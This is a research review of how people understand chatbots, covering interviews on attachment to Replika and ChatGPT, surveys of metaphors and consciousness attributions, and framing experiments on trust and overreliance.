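Vecchione and colleagues recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so they could not show how many people who start with schoolwork drift in this way. They also had no comparison group to show whether people with a more accurate theory of chatbots are less likely to drift.

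### Attachment in people who doubt that a chatbot feels

The most detailed accounts of attachment come from Manoli and colleagues' interviews, which lasted 45 to 90 minutes each. Thirteen of the 30 participants lived in the United States and the rest in 13 other countries, mostly in Europe. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and through social media groups.

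About half of the Replika users thought their chatbot really had humanlike qualities. The others were ambivalent, but many described feelings for their chatbots as strong as those they had for people. A divorced 52-year-old American man called himself "married" to his Replika, was expecting a virtual child with it, and took it for walks in the park on his phone. But he called this world "make-believe" and said he was "not ready" to believe the chatbot truly had thoughts and emotions.

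A 50-year-old woman in Slovenia fell in love with a Replika that seemed to offer the care she missed in her long-term relationship. She asked whether it ought to advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. The chatbot replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness and then erased the exchange from its memory. Her willingness to do this fits the theory of make-believe quite well.

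Other cases look more like social habit. A young man in Germany turned to ChatGPT for emotional support after moving to a new city. He doubted it was alive but said he would hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it". Another user described "automatically" treating ChatGPT as a person while knowing it was an AI, which is close to what Nass and Moon proposed.

Some users also felt responsible for their chatbot, whether or not they thought its human qualities were real. A 40-year-old American woman, whose disability limited how often she could leave home, asked what she owed her Replika, since she was the partner with a body. She regularly backed up its chats. She had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and the mentor counselled her on her relationship with the friend. She had assigned these roles herself, which suggests that a person can choose a chatbot's role in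 their life and still take that role seriously.

Most participants explained the contradiction by saying that the conversation felt real and natural at the time, but that they judged it couldn't be real when they stopped to think. People answering a questionnaire have to stop and think, so their answers may reflect this considered judgement and miss whatever guides them during a chat.

Believing in a chatbot's feelings may still matter. Many of the ChatGPT users resisted emotional involvement, and some said this was because an AI can't return genuine feelings. Their doubt that the chatbot could feel seems to have held them back. Interviews with 15 Replika users also can't settle whether those who believed it had feelings became more dependent than those who didn't.

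*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that these bonds could be personally meaningful, but that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

One of Manoli and colleagues' cases shows how hard it is to tell when a bond with a chatbot has become harmful. A 43-year-old man in Sweden stopped looking for human dates as soon as he started using Replika, which he said gave him everything he needed "without the hassle". The chatbot may have displaced a human relationship, but he might have stopped dating anyway, because he had already come to think that romance was unrealistic after a divorce and while raising a child. Many other participants described their chatbot as a supplement to human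 company, and often a temporary one.

### Chatbots that seem to have an agenda

People can doubt that a chatbot has feelings and still think it has an agenda. When Manoli and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about emotions, the users tended to think it understood them intellectually rather than by feeling them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) examined who people think controls a conversation. The researchers, based in Switzerland and Norway, built a companion chatbot called Day, asked 22 adults to chat with it for a month, and then interviewed them. The participants spent about 75 hours with Day over roughly 192 sessions.

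The researchers gave Day goals for each conversation without telling the participants. "It has a mind of its own," one woman said afterwards. When Day persisted with a subject, for instance by asking for more detail about how an event had made someone feel, participants saw more intention behind its words and sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over the conversation.

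The participants were partly right. Day was following a plan, because the researchers had written one into its instructions, though nothing suggests that it was really bored. Participants who took the intentional stance and asked what Day was trying to do would have been asking a useful question. If they made a mistake, it would have been thinking that the plan came from Day rather than from the people who built it.

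During the interviews, the researchers revealed Day's instructions, its goals and the user profile it had been working from. Some participants felt empowered by this, while others were disenchanted. The sample of 22 is too small to show which reaction is more typical. Because the reveal came after the month of chatting, it also could not show whether knowing about the goals would have changed how people used Day.

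### Mirrors, oracles and spiritual guides

People readily compare chatbots to friends, tools and search engines, but there is little evidence that they think of them as mirrors. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested a chatbot built to imitate its user as a form of mental health support with 180 people. "Mirror" was the designers' name for the chatbot, not a belief that participants brought to the study.

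The closest examples in the interviews are about self-reflection. Two of Manoli and colleagues' Replika users, aged 45 and 71, used the chatbot as a kind of diary. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants, who had stopped therapy partly because of the cost, said a chatbot helped to "dissect and pick my own brain". These accounts describe how people used the chatbots, but not what they thought was answering them or how much weight they gave to its agreement.

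To treat a chatbot as an oracle would be to believe it on its own authority. This is easy to confuse with treating it as a database, which is much better documented. The women seeking health information, the man who compared ChatGPT to Google and the eight people in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* who pictured a super searcher all thought, roughly, that the answer came from somewhere else. CNTI's interviewees still wanted a source when they took comfort from links, so they were not quite treating chatbots as oracles. Some of them came closer when they described chatbots as less biased than other sources of information, though CNTI found they had little knowledge to base this on.

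Of the three beliefs, these studies offer the least evidence that people see chatbots as spiritual guides. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users scored higher than ChatGPT users (averages of 3.68 and 2.60) on "techno-animism", the idea that an AI contains a soul or spirit. But a person could think that a chatbot has a soul without looking to it for guidance, or ask it about scripture every day and think of it as a search engine.

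## Surveys of public beliefs about chatbots

Surveys can show how common the main beliefs about chatbots are, but the results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. For example, the share of people who describe AI as a friend is 2% in one survey and 31% in another.

### Twenty metaphors for AI

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 metaphors from people in the United States. They recruited roughly 1,000 people a month through Prolific for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had participants complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They told participants that they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy. The question was about AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of image generators or film robots.

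Participants could have asked a chatbot for a metaphor, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They also had ChatGPT write 100 metaphors and threw out 276 answers that closely resembled them.

To sort the rest, they used a language model to turn each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A clustering program put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". They then added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough, which brought the share of metaphors in a group to about 90%.

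Respondents compared AI to many different things, most often a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Another 5% chose a library or encyclopedia. Together with those who chose a search engine, about one person in seven gave an answer close to the database theory. Only 2% compared AI to a friend and 1% to a god. These figures probably understate how many people held each theory, because each person gave only one metaphor and may have held several theories.

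Mirrors, which hardly came up in the interviews, made up 4%, but several of the published examples describe AI as reflecting humanity in general rather than the user's own ideas. None of the 20 groups matches the belief in a person behind a filter. That belief may be easier to find among people who jailbreak chatbots.

### Warmth, competence and human-likeness

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor on three qualities. For human-likeness, they used a language model that fills in missing words, and compared how readily it replaced "AI" with "he" or "she" and how readily with "it". The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

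log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A score above zero counts as human-like. For example, "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher".

To score metaphors for warmth, the researchers took words that earlier research had linked to warmth or coldness. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words, which gave them a direction running from cold to warm. A metaphor's score, between −1 and 1, depends on how closely its embedding aligns with this direction. They measured competence the same way.

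These methods pick up the associations of words, which may differ from what the writer believes. Someone who compares AI to a teacher "because it always has the answer" gets a human-like score without mentioning feelings. Oddly, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" were scored as warm, while "Like an imaginary friend" was scored as cold. Such errors may largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, so the scores are better for comparing groups than for judging one person.

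Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, not percentage-point changes. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and gods became more common, and comparisons to computers, search engines and mirrors became rarer.

Changes in who was surveyed may explain part of this shift. Each month's sample was new, and the share of white participants fell from 73.8% in May 2023 to 61.1% in April 2024. Cheng and colleagues found that people of colour gave warmer and more human-like metaphors, so this change alone could have raised both averages. People aged 65 or over made up only 2.7% of the first sample, far below their share of American adults, although Cheng and colleagues describe their samples as nationally representative. The data also end in August 2024, and chatbots have changed a great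 deal since then.

### How well a metaphor predicts trust

After giving a metaphor, participants rated their trust in AI on a five-point scale by saying whether they thought it would be accurate, safe and good for most people. They used a seven-point scale to rate their willingness to adopt it, including their willingness to rely on its information and share their feelings with it. Both ratings measure attitudes rather than overreliance.

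When Cheng and colleagues compared the 20 groups without accounting for the warmth, competence and human-likeness scores, "friend", "teacher", "library" and "assistant" were all associated with more trust and adoption. Once they included the scores, these four made no clear difference, but "god" and "brain" still did. People who compared AI to a god scored 0.16 points higher on trust and 0.40 points higher on adoption than the other information about them would predict. Those who called it a thief scored 0.60 points lower on trust, but there were only 57 of them.

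The researchers suggest that comparisons such as "friend" predict trust because they convey warmth and competence. That is plausible, but the warmth score comes from the same sentence as the metaphor, and a sentence about a friend will usually contain warm words. The result doesn't show that thinking of AI as a friend makes people see it as warm and therefore trust it.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in trust and adoption they could explain. The variance is the average squared error from guessing the mean score for every participant. Knowing each person's age, gender, ethnicity, survey month and frequency of AI use reduces it by 12% for trust and 10% for adoption. Adding the 20 metaphor groups reduces it by only about 3 more percentage points for trust and 2 for adoption. Adding the three scores as well reduces it by another 6 and 5 points, for totals of 21%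 and 18%.

So knowing that someone calls AI a friend rather than a tool barely helps predict how much they trust it. Beliefs may still matter, because a single label is a crude measure of what a person thinks. The scores captured more information from the same sentences, and together the labels and scores added about 9 points for trust and 8 for adoption. The calculation added frequency of use before the metaphors, so anything that both could explain was attributed to use. If seeing AI as an assistant leads people to use it more, and using it more leads them to trust it, the calculation would attribute that trust to use.

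Trusting AI could also lead people to choose kinder metaphors for it. Cheng and colleagues surveyed each person only once, and they acknowledge that their data can't show whether the metaphors affect trust or trust affects the metaphors.

Some of the smaller results are relevant to the predictions about databases and mirrors. After adjusting for the other variables in the model, people who compared AI to a mirror scored 0.17 points lower on trust, which suggests that the belief may make people more careful. Those who compared it to a search engine scored 0.10 points lower. This is only mild evidence against the idea that the database theory increases trust, because the model had already adjusted for competence, which is probably the main reason people trust search engines.

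### Looking up an answer or predicting words

An open question about metaphors doesn't reveal how people think a reply comes about. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put that question to 2,301 American adults. They later released the data, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?* When people had to say what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, they answered as follows:

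- 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database".
- 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

These figures add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to guess. Random guessing among four options would give each 25%, so the 28% may include many lucky guesses, but the 45% is too high to explain that way. Many respondents would have shared Ruth's belief that the chatbot looked up its answer about ibuprofen.

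Experience with chatbots didn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database. People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write, with 39% saying it had read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means making things up, while 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind. The question also tests knowledge of a technical word, so a person could get it wrong and still know that chatbots invent facts.

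The database answer is less wrong now than when ChatGPT first appeared, because many chatbots now search the web for some replies. Search engines have also become more like chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. As MarketBeat noted when covering another US poll, it isn't always clear how AI is surfacing the information people see online. Of the 239 LLM users surveyed by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68% said they searched for facts with an LLM "like a search engine".

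Even so, "exact answer" and "database" are both misleading, since web pages can be wrong and the model still writes the reply. Next-word prediction is therefore the best of the four options, but it doesn't cover whether the chatbot consulted a source. A better poll would have one question about where the information came from and another about what produced the wording.

Mishra suspects that people who believe in the database trust chatbots more than they should. The figures he reports don't test this, and another poll gives some reason to doubt it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. If belief in the database was still at the earlier poll's 45%, more than half of the people who held it must have been outside that 21%. The two polls surveyed different people,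 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who believe in the database expect it to contain mistakes.

Distrust of chatbots doesn't always protect users from bad decisions. In a January 2025 survey of 500 LLM users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. This question measures overreliance more directly than any question about trust, although it depends on people noticing the mistake and remembering what caused it.

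### Belief in consciousness

The best-known figure on belief in chatbot consciousness, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024). In its survey of 300 people in the United States, about two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo statement that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, slightly overstated the result, because the sample was of US citizens and not specifically ChatGPT users.

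The wording of the question supports a much weaker conclusion. Participants chose a number from 1, meaning that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, meaning that it clearly does. The two-thirds were everyone who chose a number above 1. Someone who thinks chatbot consciousness is very unlikely but not impossible might choose 2, and would be counted the same as someone who chose 100.

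*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a later survey that used the same question and scale with 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6, so at least half of the participants were at or very near the bottom of the scale. It would be just as accurate to report that most participants thought ChatGPT was probably not conscious.

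The fall from 67% to 57% may not mean that opinion changed. About half of the participants in the later study answered general knowledge questions with advice labelled as ChatGPT's before they rated its consciousness, and nobody in the earlier survey did this. If anything, those participants gave slightly higher ratings than the others, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

The same participants rated ChatGPT on 20 capacities. They gave it an average of 59 out of 100 for those related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, but only 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Most people who credit a chatbot with a mind therefore seem to imagine one that thinks but hardly feels. Only higher intelligence ratings were associated with taking more of its advice.

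What a chatbot writes may affect whether people see it as conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which people judged passages of LLM dialogue. Emotional language and the chatbot's remarks about its own thinking influenced their judgements more than how knowledgeable the chatbot seemed. The same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less, so an average can hide large effects.

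In the 2024 survey, people who used ChatGPT more also attributed more consciousness to it. Long use might persuade people that ChatGPT is conscious, or people who already sense a mind in it might enjoy using it more.

These results are hard to compare with expert opinion because the public was asked about ChatGPT as it was, while experts were asked to predict future systems. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

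### Companions and friends

Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures don't show what the young people thought the AI was, since someone can use a chatbot for company without believing that it is a friend. Gault also describes the 33% as people who "had an AI companion", which sounds much more like a lasting relationship.

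About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one too. The users' opinions of their AI companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australian users called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. Companion users were lonelier than other respondents, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

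The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers both use and belief. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened more than 4,000 American internet users and classed 27% of them as "AI companion users". Elon University (2026) announced the results in September and described this group as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with LLMs. However, people qualified if they had used an LLM in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment.

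Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, published the full results under the same title. Among the companion users, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those last two groups make up only about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

The survey also asked the same 1,000 people twice about friendship. Early on, they chose one of three descriptions of their relationship with AI. 45% called it "just a tool", 38% called it mostly a tool with some friendly conversations, and 17% called it "somewhat like a friend or confidante". Much later, when asked directly whether they considered AI to be a friend, nearly twice as many as that 17% said yes. Some people probably think of AI as mostly a tool and also as a friend, but they could choose only one description in the first question. Before the direct question, respondents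 had also answered dozens of others, many of them about feelings, support and understanding, which may have made them more inclined to call AI a friend.

| Survey | People who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | US adults, 2023–24 | Give a metaphor for how AI works | 2% compared it to a friend |
| Rainie and Husser | US companion users, 2026 | Choose one of three descriptions | 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" |
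| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The same companion users | Do you consider AI to be a friend? | 31% said yes and 15% said it was more complicated |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | The same companion users | Does AI care about your well-being? | 36% agreed that it does |
| Gault, on Gallup's survey | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Have you used AI as a companion? | 33% had |

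The 31% and the 33% measure different things. Among people who already use AI socially, 31% hold the belief, and they make up about 8% of American adults who use the internet. The 33% is the share of young people in general who reported the use.

The question about well-being comes closest to the belief that might lead to emotional dependence. Even here, people may have meant different things by agreeing. Someone like the respondent who wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does" could answer either way. The companion users were more willing to credit AI with intelligence, as Colombatto and colleagues' participants had been, and 54% thought it was smarter than they were. But 35% said that AI sometimes seemed to agree with them too much, a doubt that could protect someone who treats a chatbot as a mirror.

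Belief and use were correlated in this survey. Among people who used chatbots every day, 29% chose the description "somewhat like a friend or confidante", compared with about 10% of those who used them less often. Of the daily users, 44% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", compared with 14% of those who used it a few times a week or month. People could miss these conversations without depending on them, and they may come to see a chatbot as a friend because they talk to it every day.

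## Experiments on beliefs, trust and overreliance

The surveys couldn't show whether beliefs about chatbots change how people use them. Framing experiments come closer because they randomly assign people to hear different descriptions of the chatbot. Researchers can also vary what the chatbot writes about itself, but describing it to people beforehand leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Framing experiments have changed what people believe about chatbots and how much they say they trust them, but have had much less effect on whether people accept wrong answers.

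### Telling people that a chatbot cares

In the best-known framing experiment, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot for up to half an hour and judge it as a mental health companion. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the researchers told one group beforehand that the chatbot had no motives and simply completed text, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. The chatbots are now very old. About half of the participants talked to one built on GPT-3, an early LLM, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

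According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, most people who were told that the chatbot cared believed it afterwards, but fewer than half of those told that it was manipulative did. Liu suggested that the warning may have prompted people to form their own opinion.

The descriptions also changed people's ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot. On a seven-point scale, its average score for trustworthiness was 5.13 among people told that it cared, 4.59 among those told that it had no motives, and 3.81 among those told that it was manipulative. Its scores for giving good mental health advice were 4.52, 3.65 and 3.58. Compared with the neutral description, then, the warning about manipulation lowered trust but barely changed ratings of the advice. ELIZA scored about 2 for trustworthiness in all three groups. People found it repetitive and often nonsensical, and being told that it cared evidently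 didn't make up for that.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also reported a feedback loop between belief and conversation, similar to the one Dohnány and colleagues later simulated. They used two programs to score how positive each message was. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both programs found that both sides of the conversation became more negative as it went on. Among those who thought it cared, the chatbot's replies became slightly more positive, though only one program showed this clearly, and the people's own messages showed no upward trend. Even the downward trends were weak, since the stage of the conversation accounted for only about 1% to 3% of the variation in tone.

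This part of the study also lost the benefit of random assignment, because the researchers grouped people by the motive they named after the chat rather than by the description they had heard before it. Someone whose conversation went badly might have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a description can change people's opinion of a chatbot, but its evidence for the loop is only correlational.

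The study didn't measure overreliance either, because nobody in it had to act on the chatbot's advice. Some evidence suggests that expectations can affect decisions. In Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), Thomas Kosch of Humboldt University in Berlin compares such results to a placebo effect. In his own research, he found that people take more risks when they think an AI is supporting them.

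But people may think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after talking to an LLM, to another person or to nobody. They rated the LLMs as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet final donations did not differ between the three groups. The LLMs and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount on average (£36.70 and £35.90), which could explain why those two groups donated similar amounts, but not why their donations were no different from those of the group that received no advice.

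### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both beliefs and reliance. The researchers made three videos of under five minutes with the same narrator, the same account of how LLMs learn from data, and similar graphics. The videos differed in one part, which the researchers modelled on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how an LLM predicts the next word. The tool video covered what LLMs are good for and how to phrase a request. The companion video compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and ended by calling LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

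In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated how capable LLMs were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). Compared with the other groups, the companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, which correspond roughly to intelligence, from 4.47 to 5.00, and for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. Even after watching it, most people seem to have thought that LLMs feel little or nothing. Ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness stayed close to 1 in every group.

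Chen and colleagues asked viewers to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from the video, so some may have repeated its message without being convinced. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which suggests that viewers drew some conclusions of their own.

The other two videos didn't lower mind attribution below the level among people who watched no video. People can evidently learn that an LLM predicts words and still think it has as much of a mind as before. Viewers of the tool video said they trusted the output of LLMs more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 and 4.31 out of 7), even though the companion video made LLMs seem most like people.

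In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, none of whom used LLMs more than about twice a week, and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from "Theta", an invented chatbot. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

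Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For instance, one first stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, and later that the government had banned all diving there. The researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write contradictions that a careful reader would catch and a skimming reader would miss.

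The companion video again raised mind attribution but had no clear effect on reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

A few minutes of using Theta, an unreliable chatbot, also seems to have weakened the videos' effect on beliefs. Some participants rated the LLMs' capacities before using Theta to answer the questions, and others rated them afterwards. Among viewers of the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for those who hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 for those who had. The difference was similar among viewers of the tool video.

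Chen and colleagues did find one effect on reliance. Participants agreed with answers that contradicted themselves 62% of the time, compared with 85% for consistent answers. Viewers of the machine video agreed with the contradictory answers even less often, at 57%. They may have read more critically because they had just learned that an LLM generates words based on probability.

It is less clear that this caution helped them. Half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting them all would have been wrong half the time. Across all the groups, people scored about 45% whether Theta's answers were consistent or not. Caution might be more useful outside the experiment, where a person who spots a contradiction can look for another source. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 43% of the contradictory answers and 22% of the consistent ones, but Theta couldn't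 reply.

### Worse than tossing a coin

Participants agreed with 70.7% of Theta's correct answers and 79.7% of its incorrect ones. When a question has only two options, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the average score works out as follows:

(70.7% + (100% − 79.7%)) / 2 = 45.5%

Chen and colleagues' separate estimates of accuracy give nearly the same result, 46%. Someone who ignored Theta and tossed a coin would have scored 50% on average.

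The choice of questions explains this better than the idea that people find false answers more convincing than true ones. The questions came from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which based 32 questions on children's books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Hard questions suit a study of reliance, because people who know the answer don't need a chatbot. But if fewer than half of people get a two-option question right, most lean towards the wrong answer. Many people presumably assume, for example, that gorillas have far more hairs per square inch than humans do, when the density is about the same.

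Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already thought. Consistent with this, people were more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong than when it was right (5.10 versus 4.82 out of 7), and they spent about eight seconds less on the question.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose everyone starts with their own answer and, when Theta disagrees, is equally likely to switch whether Theta is right or wrong. The two agreement rates then imply that people would have scored 41% without Theta, and that they switched about half the time when it disagreed with them. The table applies these figures to 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones.

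| What the person does | Theta is right | Theta is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Already had the same answer as Theta | 41 | 59 |
| Switches to Theta's answer | 30 | 21 |
| Keeps a different answer | 29 | 20 |

On these assumptions, a person agreed with 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but Theta misled them in only 21 of those cases, since they would have been wrong anyway in the other 59. Theta would even have improved their score slightly, from 41% to 45.5%, because without it they would have had more wrong answers than right ones. The real proportions may be different, since Chen and colleagues didn't record what people thought before they saw Theta's answer, and some people probably had no answer in mind.

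A chatbot that confirms a user's mistake can still do harm, particularly if the user takes its agreement as an independent opinion. But this is a different problem from a chatbot talking someone out of a correct answer, and it might need a different remedy. Researchers can't distinguish the two just by counting how often people agree with a chatbot.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

The form of an answer influenced reliance much more than the videos did. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used the same 12 questions in an experiment with 308 people, and varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

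| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Links only | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with incorrect ones. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, but with only 70% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, which appeared in the explanations for only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues later varied the contradictions deliberately and found a larger gap.

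In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a similar experiment with numerical estimates. People gave ChatGPT's advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less weight when the explanation contained signs that the advice was poor.

The links appear to have helped mainly when people opened them. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link, 24% if they had ignored the links, and 20% if there were none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

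Ruth would therefore be safer if her belief that her chatbot looks things up led her to open the official leaflet, rather than just feel reassured by a list of links. Theta's links were also better than many that people encounter, because the researchers had checked that the links were genuine and relevant.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Colombatto and colleagues' 2025 experiment avoids one of the problems with Theta. Its 410 participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers could therefore distinguish people who switched from people who had agreed all along. The advice contradicted the first answer on 39% of the questions, and people switched in 58% of those cases.

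Switching made almost no difference to their scores. The advice really came from people who had taken an earlier version of the test, and it was right 62.5% of the time. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time, and their final answers 63.1%. This made the advice easy to control, but it also means the experiment measured willingness to take advice more than harmful overreliance.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the 100-point intelligence scale. People who attributed more experience to it, meaning the capacity to feel, switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that these people may have expected a chatbot with emotions to be volatile or biased.

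The researchers also asked participants directly about ChatGPT's consciousness, and found strong evidence that those who saw it as more conscious did not take more of its advice. If anything, they took slightly less. Yet these participants said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, so if the researchers had relied on a questionnaire about trust, they would have concluded that people who see ChatGPT as more conscious also rely on it more.

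For factual questions, it is probably riskier to see a chatbot as an oracle than as a mind with feelings. Chen and colleagues checked the same relationship in their own data and found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs agreed with Theta more often, while emotional capacities made no clear difference. The result for intelligence is more convincing because the two studies both found it using different questions, advice and measures of reliance.

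But neither study assigned these beliefs at random. Years of good answers from ChatGPT might lead someone both to rate it as intelligent and to take its advice, in which case that experience would explain the reliance more than the belief would. People who know little geography might defer to anything that seems to know more. Colombatto and colleagues could at least check whether taking the advice had changed the ratings, and the average intelligence rating was similar whether people were asked before or after the task.

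Differences between kinds of user could explain some of the link between attributing feelings to ChatGPT and taking less of its advice. People who often used social chatbots such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice about populations. A question about population also gives people little reason to care whether their adviser can feel. Colombatto and colleagues point out that this may matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

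The companion video raised attributed intelligence but not reliance. Attributed intelligence may still increase reliance, but by too little for the experiment to detect. In Chen and colleagues' data, a cognitive rating one point higher went with an increase in agreement from about 75% to 78%. The video raised that rating by only about half a point. Even if the whole relationship were causal, agreement should have risen by only about one and a half percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The video results therefore show that a five-minute description has little effect on reliance, but they don't rule out an effect from a much stronger belief built up over years.

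People can also attribute intelligence to a chatbot without treating it as an oracle. They can rate its reasoning highly and still check what it writes. No participants in these experiments were told that a chatbot was an oracle or a database, so the experiments didn't directly test the prediction that such a belief leads people to accept more wrong answers. The tool video perhaps came closest, because it presented LLMs as a source of useful information. Its viewers in the first study reported the most trust in LLM output, but those in the second agreed with Theta no more than other participants did.

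### Error rates in experiments and in real use

Theta was wrong half of the time, and the advice in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment was wrong more than a third of the time. Researchers need many errors because they can measure overreliance only when participants have a wrong answer to accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably met more unreliable answers than people do in ordinary use. The researchers also produced Theta's errors deliberately, by giving GPT-4o the wrong answer and asking it to argue for it.

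*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* includes a smaller study of unstaged errors. In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in 9 of those 13 the person ended up with the same wrong answer. When its first answer was right, people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. The sample is tiny and the researchers picked the questions, so 13 in 48 is not a typical error rate, even for 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would probably get most of these questions right.

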